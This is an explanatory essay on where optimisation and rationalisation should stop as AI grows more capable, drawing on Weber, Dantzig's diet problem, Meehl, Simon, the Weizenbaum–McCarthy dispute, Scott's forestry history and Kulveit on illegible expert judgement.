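# Should AI optimise every part of human life? The debate over where rationalisation should end

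## What optimisation, rationalisation and legibility mean

Optimisation is the search for the option that makes a chosen quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Engineers use it to shape cars and wind turbines, and firms use it to manage supply chains, as the writer Phil Tinline recounts in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*. Modern artificial intelligence also depends on it, because developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score on an objective. As these systems become more capable, they could plan more of life, from medical treatment and school timetables to friendships and government policy. People disagree about whether AI should optimise all of these things, and the disagreement is older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) was already asking during the First World War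 what it means to live in a society that expects to calculate everything.

### What an optimisation problem needs

Suppose, for example, that Marta wants to learn Spanish and has two free hours on each of five weekday evenings. Her options are the ways she could fill those hours. Her objective is to remember as many new words as possible on Sunday, which she measures with a test. Her constraints are the limits that any plan must respect. Flashcards stop working after an hour in any one evening, and the local class meets only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, for an hour each time. She knows from past weeks roughly how many words each activity helps her remember.

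| Activity | Words remembered per hour | Most hours possible | Hours in the top-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashcards | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Class | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Spanish films | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Dinner with friends | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The top plan yields 85 words and leaves out dinner with friends, though Marta never judged her friends worthless. They speak no Spanish, so an hour with them adds nothing to Sunday's score, while any other use of the hour adds something.

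Marta can bring the dinners back by adding another constraint, that one whole evening a week is for friends. The best plan then gives up a Monday, Wednesday or Friday, because those evenings yield 15 words each against 20 for a class night, and the total falls to 70. It includes only one evening with friends, since a second would lose another 15 words. Or she can give dinner a score of its own, in units equivalent to words, though she can't work out the right score from the arithmetic. At 4 an hour, dinner replaces all three hours of film. At 9 it replaces the class as well, and at 13 it takes all ten hours, leaving no time for Spanish. A more careful model would let the tenth hour of dinner count for less than the first, which makes these shifts less abrupt but gives Marta more numbers to pick.

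In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023), two researchers at ETH Zurich, define optimisation in general terms. Given a set of options M and an objective f, optimisation is the process of choosing an x in M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M. Constraints determine which options belong to M. The demanding part is f, which must rank all the options in a single order, so that any two can be compared.

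Without such an order, the search may have no single answer. Carissimo and Korecki imagine a customer at a fruit stall who refuses to compare the value of apples and oranges and can afford ten apples, or five of each, or one apple and nine oranges. The customer can rule out four apples and five oranges, because five of each is affordable and gives an extra apple at no loss. The options that can't be ruled out this way form what economists call the Pareto front, and the customer has to choose among them on some other ground. A second optimisation could pick the objective for the first, but it would need its own objective, and so on without end. Carissimo and Korecki conclude that somebody has to make a value choice before the optimising starts.

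They also argue that the method is only as good as its model of the world, and that models of social life are much less accurate than models in physics because outside influences keep acting on a society. But a rough model may still be better than none. Marta's table is surely wrong in detail, but she would probably learn more Spanish by following it than by following her whims.

The goal must also be measurable, which is a harder requirement to meet. Carissimo and Korecki doubt that trust, friendship and love always are, unless they are tied to something countable. Kevin Kelly, a technology journalist on the enthusiasts' side, made the same point in a remark that Tinline quotes: "Meaningfulness is very hard to measure, which makes it very hard to optimize." Read literally, the remark correctly describes what the method needs, though Tinline takes it as a sign that optimisers ignore whatever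 has no number. It doesn't settle what people should do about goods they cannot measure. They might look for a stand-in, protect the goods with a constraint, as Marta did, or leave that part of life unoptimised.

### Weber on calculation, means and ends

Weber gave his best-known account of calculation in "Science as a Vocation", a lecture to students in Munich. According to the historian Keith Tribe's *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"* (2018), he delivered it on 7 November 1917 and revised it heavily for publication in 1919. The central passages, excerpted in English as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life* (2006), use the example of a streetcar. Most passengers do not know what makes it move, and they do not need to, because they can count on how it behaves. People who live without machines know far more about their own tools. The modern passenger differs from them in believing that anyone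 who wished could find out how the car works, since no mysterious force is at work in it and one can, "in principle, master all things by calculation".

Rationalisation is Weber's name for the spread of calculation, rules and planned efficiency through social life. He called the accompanying loss of magic the disenchantment of the world, in which people use technical means where their ancestors appealed to spirits. Many readers equate disenchantment with rationalisation. The sociologist Christian Etzrodt collected Weber's statements on disenchantment in *Max Weber's rationalization processes* (2024), found only a handful, and argues that the word mostly meant the elimination of magic. On that reading, disenchantment is one part of rationalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* sums up as growing knowledge, growing impersonality and tighter control.

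Government offices are the clearest example of the broader change. Weber's *Bureaucracy* (1921) describes a modern official who has fixed duties, keeps written files and follows general rules that a newcomer can learn, whereas older rulers granted favours case by case. Such an office makes conduct predictable even if it optimises nothing, and it produces records and comparable cases that an optimiser can later use.

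Rationalisation could also affect people who did not want it. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), Weber described the merchants who bought cloth from peasant weavers in the earlier nineteenth century. These merchants worked perhaps five or six hours a day, made a respectable living and spent long hours in the tavern. Then a young man from one of their families would choose his weavers carefully, supervise them closely, visit customers himself and cut prices to raise turnover. Competitors who refused to do the same went out of business. The leisurely way of life disappeared although nobody had decided to abolish it. At the end of the book, in the text he revised in 1920, Weber generalises the point: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." The passage closes with the image of an iron cage.

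Weber had mixed views about calculation. In the same book, he grants that scientific organisation freed the productivity of labour from the bodily limits of the individual worker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as deeply ambivalent: predictable institutions make people freer by helping them pursue their own ends, but can also turn them into cogs. When some students complained that science had become mere calculation, as in a factory, Weber replied that they understood neither laboratories nor factories, since both depend on somebody having an idea and nobody can force one to come (full lecture text in Labaree, 2019). He also told his audience that he thought science was worth doing, and that his own work was his answer to that question.

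Weber did draw a line between means and ends. People can use science to work out which means an end requires, what side effects those means have, and what holding a particular value commits them to, but science cannot determine which value they should hold. Weber remarked that engineers rarely notice this limit because someone has usually already given them the end. He compared conflicting ultimate values to warring gods. The Sermon on the Mount teaches believers not to resist evil, while under a different ethic people must resist it or share the blame if it wins. Experiments cannot settle which ethic is right, so each person has to choose.

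A utilitarian would reject this picture. Utilitarianism holds that everyone should maximise total well-being, and if that is right, competing values can be measured on a common scale after all. But the utilitarian has to argue for that scale, and the argument is about ends. Calculation can begin once people accept it. The fruit-stall example leads to the same conclusion more directly.

Weber warned that people can rationalise life from quite different starting points and in different directions, which discussions of "more" or "less" rational societies tend to overlook. England, for instance, was far ahead in economic rationalisation but behind in the logical ordering of private law, which late Roman jurists had carried much further. A merchant who lives for the sake of the business is rational if the goal is profit but irrational if the goal is personal happiness. Calling a way of living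 "optimised" therefore conveys very little unless the objective is named.

### Proxies and legibility

When what people want is hard to measure, they usually measure something near it, called a proxy. Weber described how German universities competed for students and could count enrolments but not scholarship. They therefore treated a lecturer's ability to draw a crowd as a test of the lecturer's worth, although students often came for the lecturer's temperament or even the inflection of their voice. Weber wrote from experience and gave no figures. Carissimo and Korecki describe a stronger version in the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Students practise its format or cheat, and families with money buy tutoring, until the score reflects wealth as well as ability. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a proxy stops tracking what people want once they push it hard as a target.

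Legibility is how easily an outside institution or system can read, record and compare something. An institution needs it to measure anything from a distance. The political scientist James C. Scott's best-known example is a forest replanted in countable rows, but in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) he explains the idea through names. Local names work well for people who know the place. "Anna at the mill" is enough in a village with one mill. Official names have to help a stranger find the right person across many villages, so the state standardises them. *About this Issue*, the editors' piece in the same exchange, notes that a state depends on this kind of knowledge, which is scarce and costly.

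Legibility and optimisation are separate things. A census, for example, makes a population legible without maximising anything. Nor does illegibility always protect people. Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist J. Bradford DeLong gave the example of the countryside under the emperor Justinian in the sixth century. Justinian's officials could not see well what happened there, and a great landlord, Flavius Apion, had enforcers who beat tenants when they displeased him. But Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, as DeLong noted, so better records might have ended up in the hands of the man they were meant to restrain.

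### Three questions that the debate runs together

One of Weber's examples separates three questions that later writers often mix. A physician keeps a dying patient alive although the patient begs for release and the relatives agree. The first question is whether the treatment works, and it does, because the patient lives. The second is whether it is good that the patient lives on in this state, a question Weber observed was outside the scope of medicine. The third is who may decide, and under the penal code in Weber's Germany, neither the patient, the family nor the doctor could. Several countries have since legalised some form of assisted dying, which changed who decides but not the technique for prolonging life.

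Any proposal to let AI optimise part of life raises three questions: whether optimisation works in that domain, whether it would be good if it worked, and who has the right to decide. Answering one rarely answers another. For example, an adult may be a poor judge of whom to marry and still be the only person with the right to accept a marriage proposal made to them.

Critics of optimisation confuse what AI can do with what it should do when they argue that it should stay out of friendship because nobody can measure friendship. If a system learned to predict which friendships would last, these critics would need a different reason, perhaps that friends picked from a ranking mean less to each other, or that only the two people concerned may choose. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they show that a system predicts better than people do and assume that it should therefore decide.

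The case for optimising widely begins with the harm done by not optimising. Suppose a clinic has 100 doses of a drug that cures one patient in ten in one group and one in two in another. If it splits the doses evenly out of habit, it cures 30 people. If it gives them all to the second group, and that group is large enough, it cures 50. The habit leaves 20 more people ill, and they did not choose it. People are harmed in much the same way when a welfare office cannot find the poor and so cannot pay them. The Ideas Letter recounts that George Dantzig, a mathematician who planned for the US Air Force in the 1940s, had no patience with leaders who claimed to have considered all the alternatives, because the number of possible plans was astronomical. Even Tinline, a critic, thinks that governments could learn from Dantzig's insistence on a clear objective, and that optimisation might prove vital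 to reducing waste.

Disease, poverty and error also persist when nobody optimises, so anyone who wants to keep a part of life free of calculation has to count them among the possible harms. But even in the clinic, the first group gets nothing, and some people would call that unfair whatever the total. Handing Marta's dinners over to an optimiser would be even harder to justify, because one would have to believe that some score captures what the dinners are for and that Marta had agreed to be bound by it.

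## 1940s to 1976: optimisation becomes a model of reason, and Weizenbaum objects

Before the Second World War, people who planned armies and supply lines rarely wrote down a quantity to maximise. George Dantzig, the Air Force mathematician, noted in his 2002 memoir, *Linear Programming*, that a 1936 thesis had cited 42 papers on systems of linear inequalities, the mathematics that planning would later use, and that none of the papers included an objective. He thought the reason was practical, since there are more than 10^100 ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs, too many for any computer to compare one by one. Planners relied instead on a leader's experience and on ground rules set by those in authority.

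In 1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective. His technique, linear programming, applies when costs and results grow in proportion to the amount of each activity, as they did in Marta's timetable. The plans that satisfy all the constraints then form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, at least one corner of the solid is a best plan. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, never to a worse one, and stops when no neighbour is better. It can find the best plan without checking most of the others.

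When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a meeting of economists, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann answered on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method if their problem fits its axioms, and not otherwise. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right, though linear inequalities can approximate much of the world.

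### The cheapest adequate diet

The first large test of the simplex method was a question about food. The economist George Stigler had asked in 1945 how a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds could meet nine nutritional requirements as cheaply as possible, choosing from 77 foods. Let x_j be the dollars he spends each day on food j, a_ij the amount of nutrient i that one dollar of that food buys, and b_i the least he needs of that nutrient. The problem is then to

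minimise x_1 + x_2 + … + x_77

subject to a_i1·x_1 + a_i2·x_2 + … + a_i77·x_77 ≥ b_i for each of the nine nutrients, with no x_j below zero.

The man needed 3,000 calories a day, 70 grams of protein, 0.8 grams of calcium and 12 milligrams of iron, plus set amounts of vitamins A and C, thiamine, riboflavin and niacin. According to price data reproduced in Google's programming tutorial *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a dollar's worth of dried navy beans in 1939 provided 26,900 calories and 1,691 grams of protein, while a dollar's worth of sirloin steak provided only 2,900 calories and 166 grams of protein.

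Stigler knew of no method that was sure to find the minimum. He eliminated 62 of the foods, worked on the remaining 15 by trial and error, and arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year. Dantzig (1990) reports in *The Diet Problem* that in the autumn of 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days applying the simplex method and got $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's estimate.

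| Food | Stigler's estimate, per year | Exact optimum, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | 378 lb |
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | 299 lb |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | 111 lb |
| Spinach | 23 lb | 23 lb |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | none |
| Beef liver | none | 2.6 lb |
| Cost in 1939 prices | $39.93 | $39.66 |

The right-hand column shows a modern computer's solution for Google's version of the data. It is three cents below the clerks' answer, presumably because of rounding.

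On the exact diet, the man eats a pound of dried beans every day. The diet is monotonous because a corner solution needs no more foods than the number of requirements it meets exactly. Here it meets five exactly (calories, calcium, riboflavin and vitamins A and C), so it contains five foods. It provides about twice the protein he needs, but the calculation gives no credit for extra protein or for flavour. Stigler did not recommend the diet to anyone. His article noted, in a footnote that enraged a government home economist Dantzig consulted, that official low-cost diets cost twice as much. The comparison is useful even if nobody eats the diet, because it suggests how much of a poor family's food bill pays for things other than nutrients.

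A different objective produces a very different diet. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, minimised calories instead of cost, on the grounds that Americans were now more likely to be fat than poor. The resulting daily diet was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ, for 349 calories. Smith had already excluded some foods as unpalatable, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was a value judgement. A later proposal, *The Cost of Decent Subsistence*, made enjoyment the objective. It estimated how much people like a food depending on how much of it they eat and how often, then maximised total preference within a budget and the nutritional limits. Nobody would eat Stigler's diet, which is a good argument against minimising cost alone, but not against optimising meals.

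Dantzig found out how hard it is to state the whole problem when he tried to follow a diet chosen by a linear program. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight. He entered data on more than 500 foods into a computer at the RAND Corporation and had it find the diet of under 1,500 calories a day that would make him feel fullest. He used the weight of the food minus its water as a proxy for fullness. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, and pointed out that they solved models to produce schedules for other people to follow.

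The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because the data source listed vinegar as containing no water. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food. The second menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He stirred four into a cup of hot water, had to spit it out, and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. After Dantzig capped the cubes, the next menu included two pounds of bran a day, and after he capped the bran, it included two pounds of molasses. Then his wife, Anne, told him she had seen some good ideas in the menus and would put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

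Dry weight is probably a fair guide to how filling ordinary meals are, but it failed when a computer searched for the diet that maximised it. Each mistake could be fixed once someone noticed it, and Dantzig noticed quickly because he had to drink the bouillon himself. Fulkerson's other people might have had more trouble getting a revision. Anne found the computer useful by treating its menus as advice.

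### Expected utility

The diet problem leaves out chance, since each food always has the same price and the same nutrients. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with uncertain outcomes in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose an action a may lead to outcomes o_1 to o_n with probabilities p_1 to p_n, and u(o) is a number representing how much a person values outcome o. The expected utility of the action is

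EU(a) = p_1·u(o_1) + p_2·u(o_2) + … + p_n·u(o_n),

and the rational choice is the action with the highest total.

A hypothetical patient can expect 14 more years of life without an operation. With it, she has an 80% chance of 20 more years and a 20% chance of dying in surgery. If her utility is the number of years, the operation scores 0.8 × 20 = 16 and declining it scores 14, so she should have it. But she may care more about the next few years than about distant ones. If her utility is instead the square root of the number of years, the same figures give a score of about 3.58 for the operation and 3.74 for declining it, so she should decline.

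Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function u. She must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not run in a circle. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it would decide her choice. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The customer at the fruit stall, who would not compare apples with oranges, fails the first condition.

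The theorem allows u to represent the preferences of a saint or a glutton, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate anything. But it gave people a respectable reason to equate being rational with maximising a number, and to think that someone who would not rank two goods was confused. Bultheel (2026), in a review of Benjamin Recht's *The Irrational Decision*, gives the resulting everyday definition of rationality as making decisions on a quasi-mathematical basis so as to optimise some benefit.

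### Formulas against clinicians

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and in medicine, education and law, experienced professionals had usually estimated them. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether formulas could estimate them better. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether prisoners would violate parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. In one, counsellors interviewed university students and saw their test scores, but predicted their grades no better than an equation that used only high-school rank and an aptitude test score.

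Later reviews also found mechanical prediction more accurate than human judgement, though the advantage was modest. A meta-analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues (2000) put it at about 10% on average. Depending on how they analysed the data, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and human judgement in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), who looked at mental health practitioners, put the advantage at about 13%. Even when the two are equally accurate, a formula is the better choice in many offices because it is cheap and always gives the same answer for the same data.

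The advantage of statistical prediction depends on having a clearly defined outcome, good data and comparable past cases, according to Recht's account as summarised in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. Meehl himself gave an example of a case that past data don't cover. A formula may correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the cinema on Fridays, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Such exceptions do occur, but experts who are free to override a formula tend to see them too often.

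Better prediction also settles only part of a decision. A parole formula may estimate that a prisoner has a 20% chance of reoffending. Whether 20% is low enough for release depends on how the board weighs the prisoner's liberty against a possible victim's safety, and records of past cases don't show how much weight each should get. But if the formula predicts reoffending more accurately than the board does, the board has little excuse for relying on its own estimate of the risk.

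### Simon on good-enough choices and on cities

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who also helped found AI research, knew this mathematics well. Dantzig lists him among the contributors to the first conference on it, held in Chicago in 1949. In the 1950s Simon argued that real people and organisations can't choose the way the theory describes, because they don't know all their options and can't work out all the consequences. Instead, they do what he called satisficing. They set a standard for what is good enough, look through the options as they turn up, and take the first that meets it. They raise the standard if many options pass and lower it if none does.

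A planner matching 70 men to 70 jobs might stop at the first assignment that gives every man work similar to what he has done before. A defender of optimisation could reply that this planner is still optimising, once the time and effort of searching are counted. But to find the best moment to stop, the planner would need to know how good the unexamined assignments are likely to be and how much time and effort further searching would take, which is more than he needed to know in the first place.

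Faster computers weaken this case for satisficing. A laptop can now solve the 70-man problem exactly in a fraction of a second, so a planner with a sound measure of each man's value in each job has no reason to accept a merely satisfactory assignment. If human limits were the only reason to leave things unoptimised, that reason would weaken as AI improved.

Simon had a different reason when he wrote about cities. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, he argued that designers of systems as complex as cities, buildings or economies must give up trying to optimise a hypothetical utility function. They should also consider that different styles of design may all be desirable, without needing to rank them. Variety, he wrote in a passage quoted by Programmable Mutter, "may be a desirable end in itself", provided the results stay within satisfactory limits. One of his reasons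 was that variety lets people value the search as well as its outcome. City planning might then be a creative activity that many residents take part in, instead of something planners did to meet residents' needs for them.

A better computer would not change that argument. Suppose an AI system could produce overnight the park that the residents would have designed after a year of meetings. They would have the same park but lose whatever the year of designing it would have been worth to them. Some might lose a great deal, while those who hate meetings would be relieved.

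Residents have a real part in the design only if the result depends on what they decide, including what the park is for, so the objective can't be complete before they start. An optimiser could include participation in its objective by awarding points for each resident who attends. That might raise attendance, but the residents would not be designing anything if the system had already determined the meeting's conclusion. Simon was tentative about all this, writing "perhaps" and adding that people would need the wits to organise it. He also kept the satisfactory limits. Residents don't need to express themselves through the water mains, so engineers can optimise those while residents argue about the square.

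### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a broader objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate treatment. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan described the book as about the immorality of giving computers "tasks that ought to be done only by humans".

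That March, John McCarthy (1976), who had named artificial intelligence and led Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted a hostile review that he later published as "An Unreasonable Book". He charged Weizenbaum with using computing to support the view that science gives a morally wrong picture of the world, and with making extreme statements that he contradicted a few pages later. Weizenbaum answered on 16 April and McCarthy replied within days. Some of the exchange was about Vietnam, the Defense Department and academic appointments at MIT, but the rest bears directly on where rationalisation should end.

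McCarthy had taken the book to argue that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum denied having argued this and quoted his own statement that he could see "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He claimed that because a computer learns from a different experience of the world, its intelligence must always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy gave the counterexample of people who are both deaf and blind, who miss most of what others see and hear yet arrive at a strikingly similar view of the world.

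The example shows that a mind can do without much of ordinary experience, but not all of it, since deaf-blind people still have bodies, get hungry and have families. But if alienness matters because an alien therapist would misunderstand patients, it should make the therapy worse. If a machine understood patients as well as human therapists do, by any test anyone could devise, this part of Weizenbaum's case would have little support.

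The argument about psychotherapy was closer. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of humanity that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". McCarthy wrote that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He proposed testing a computer therapist for efficacy and side effects, like any other treatment. But he thought work on one was premature and knew of no program he would support, so the two men disagreed far more about the principle than about what any clinic should do in 1976.

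McCarthy's answer handles the harm to patients well, because researchers can ask patients whether they feel more like objects after treatment and compare them with patients who saw a human therapist. It is much weaker on the harm to culture, because a clinical trial compares two groups in the same society. If machine therapy slowly changed how everyone thought about being human, it would change both groups, and the trial would find no difference. Researchers could compare countries or decades, but so much else differs between those that the evidence would be weak. Weizenbaum, however, had no evidence that the change would happen, and his caution would leave some people in distress without help because they can't find or afford a therapist. He also called the cost *prohibitive*, which is a judgement about its size relative to the benefits. On this point he was asking people to count something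 they had left out, and a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh it.

Weizenbaum objected more firmly to computers acting as judges. McCarthy had once asked in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. In his book, Weizenbaum called the question a monstrous obscenity. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions, and might sometimes make correct ones, but held that they would always make them on a basis no human being should be willing to accept. In his review of the book, McCarthy stood by his answer, so long as "tell" meant "eventually tell".

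Suppose human courts convict 5 of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine would convict 2. Keeping human judges would then mean sending three more of every 100 innocent defendants to prison, and Weizenbaum's charge of "obscenity" would not adequately justify that to them. His "ought not" looks weak if a machine is much more accurate at determining who did what, since later evidence can prove a court wrong on that question. Courts should at least have to consider the machine's findings.

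But a judge also decides how much punishment a crime deserves and whether to show mercy. No later event shows whether the sentence was right in the way that a new offence shows that a parole prediction was wrong. Someone has to choose a standard before anyone can say that a machine sentences better, and a society appoints judges partly to make that choice and answer for it. Weizenbaum's objection here rests on the view that a person whom the state punishes is owed a decision by someone who can be made to defend it, so a machine's greater accuracy wouldn't refute the objection. He asserted this view more than he argued for it, and a critic could say that defendants would rather have a fair sentence than an answerable judge.

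McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about what to blame when calculation goes wrong. McCarthy wrote that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions, not with rationality. Dantzig's vinegar is an example. Weizenbaum said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether computing, science, religion or a political dogma, is enough to understand it. These views are compatible. When Weizenbaum pointed out that people do not learn from science who their children are, McCarthy conceded that in some areas present scientific theories may be worse than unguided common sense. If so, a planner needs some way to identify those areas, and one of the few available is the common sense of the people who have to live with the plan.

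McCarthy also objected that if some research is obscene, somebody has to say which. He asked for a definition and wanted to know how a graduate student in AI could be sure of staying within it. He had seen vague moral principles attract people who wanted to be priests, and he suspected that reformers wanted the power to approve scientific work in advance. Weizenbaum answered that people don't need experts to tell them what is right, which is attractive but doesn't help the student. His two examples do suggest a narrower rule than the one he defended. It would still exclude machine judges, because defendants don't choose their court, but it would allow machine therapists for adults who know what they are choosing. Such an adult mostly takes the risk on herself, and a ban would overrule her to prevent a cultural harm that nobody had measured.

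## 1998 to 2026: the case for leaving parts of life illegible

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes a harm that foresters could measure in cubic metres of timber, whereas nobody had measured the harm to culture that Weizenbaum feared. The book begins in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials turned woodland into something they could count and, according to Scott, damaged the timber harvest. It goes on to discuss planned cities, Soviet collective farms and forced villages in Tanzania, but the forestry example is the easiest to follow.

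### From counting trees to planting them in rows

The rulers of these states wanted a steady income from wood, so they needed to know how much each forest held and how much they could cut every year without running out. Scott describes an early method that Johann Gottlieb Beckmann used. Assistants walked through the forest side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the matching colour into every tree they passed. Each man started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could work out the stock by subtracting the nails that came back. Later foresters measured sample trees, calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size and age contained, and drew up tables that converted a count of trees into a volume of timber.

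These tables left out most of what villagers took from the forest, including leaves to feed their animals, fruit, kindling, bark for tanning leather, and resin. At this stage the tables were only an incomplete description, and the villagers could carry on as before.

The foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth, felled the old mixed woodland and planted trees of a single age in straight rows, often only Norway spruce, which grew fast and sold well. They could now estimate the stock of a whole forest from a few samples, and workers with little training could look after it. The first crop grew very well, and foresters in other countries copied the method.

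Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so any damage would show mainly in the second crop, after the men who planted the first had died. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production over two or three generations of pure spruce at 20% to 30%. Scott's explanation is that the first crop had lived off soil that the old mixed forest built up. Storms and insects also did more damage in stands where every tree was alike. Foresters eventually hung nest boxes for birds that had once nested in hollow trees, and brought back ants and spiders.

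### What happened to the second crop

Forestry records only partly support the story of decline. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that the first serious evidence of falling yields appeared in Germany in the 1920s, and that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the forestry professor Julian Evans attributes much of the poor growth in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. In south-western Sweden, second-generation spruce produced 40% more wood in its first 40 years than the first generation had. Yields from successive crops of other species, which the FAO review also covers, have varied widely.

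| Plantation | Change from one crop to the next | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Radiata pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30% lower | Burning of debris, loss of organic matter, weeds |
| Patula pine, Swaziland | Third crop 11% higher than the second on most soils | Foresters left the debris on the ground; some trees may have been genetically better |
| Chinese fir, subtropical China | Second crop about 10% lower, third up to 40% lower again | Removal of whole trees, burning, soil erosion |

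The Australian foresters found the causes, changed their methods and planted better stock, and their later crops grew substantially better than the first. They kept the single species but avoided the outcome Scott describes by measuring more, including changes in the soil.

These records do not prove that monocultures are harmless. FAO found only four major studies of successive crops, because few foresters keep records for that long. Trees across Europe now grow faster than they did 50 years earlier, partly because of extra carbon dioxide in the air and nitrogen in the rain, and this faster growth could be hiding damage to the soil. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022. Gabriel Popkin's article for *Science*, excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), describes a bare, bramble-covered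 slope that had been green with neatly arranged spruce four years before. Climate change triggered this dieback, and no forester in 1800 could have forecast it. But even without knowing how conditions will change, a landowner who plants one species risks losing everything at once if they stop suiting it.

The older forest was not safe under local control either. In *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, Hölzl and Oosthoek describe how European forest cover shrank under human use, then expanded again after the arrival of modern forestry, which came early to the German states. Forestry may not explain all of the recovery, since it generally coincided with industrialisation and the growth of towns.

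Scott's account also makes the foresters sound more united than they were. From the 1870s and 1880s, a movement within German forestry attacked clearcutting and single-species stands for threatening future yields. In 1922, the Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman mocked trees "standing like soldiers in straight lines" and recommended mixing beech among conifers because its fallen leaves fertilised the soil. He wanted more timber, and recommended clearcutting in northern Sweden because he thought the soil there needed sunlight. His case counts against the view that calculation naturally leads to straight rows, because he also calculated but took more of the forest into account.

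So optimising for timber destroys the timber in some forests but not in others. Even if every later crop of spruce had flourished, the villagers would still have lost the fodder, kindling and resin they needed from the forest. The plan left them out for the same reason that Marta's first timetable left out her friends, which is that they added nothing to the objective. Unlike Marta, who could change her objective, the villagers had no say over the treasury's.

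### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Scott calls the knowledge that planners miss metis, a Greek word for the practical skill people acquire by dealing with changing local conditions. In one example, Squanto, a Native American, told English settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac that gave a fixed date would mislead them in a late spring or a colder valley, but the oak leaves respond to much the same weather as the maize. Scott also describes Paris taxi drivers who, when they had a grievance, brought the streets to a halt by obeying every traffic regulation, because traffic normally flowed only if drivers knew when to ignore the regulations.

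Squanto's rule fits in one sentence, so a planner could have learned it by asking. Cases are harder when experts can't say what they know. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay "Limits to Legibility" (2022) that this is normal for skilled judgement, and used AlphaGo to show why. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines a tree search with a neural network. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Anyone who knows the rules can follow such a sequence, so it could serve as an argument. The network estimates how promising a position is, using a great many internal numbers that training adjusted over a huge number of games. There is no short list of reasons behind that estimate, yet the search depends on it to tell good positions from bad ones.

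Suppose someone demands a justification for AlphaGo's moves. Its engineers could make it display a few sequences of moves that happen to agree with the network's estimate. A novice might find them convincing but would learn very little about why a move was good. Or the engineers could shift computing time from the network to search, and the program would play worse.

Kulveit expects the same demand to have similar effects on people. A grandmaster who plays only the moves he can best justify will become a weaker player. Someone who has reached a sound conclusion through long experience may later invent an argument for it, then give up the conclusion when the argument is defeated, even though the conclusion never rested on it. Kulveit still thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. He advises people who cannot explain a judgement to state where it comes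 from, such as having played Go at national level, and to rely on it where it does better than explicit reasoning.

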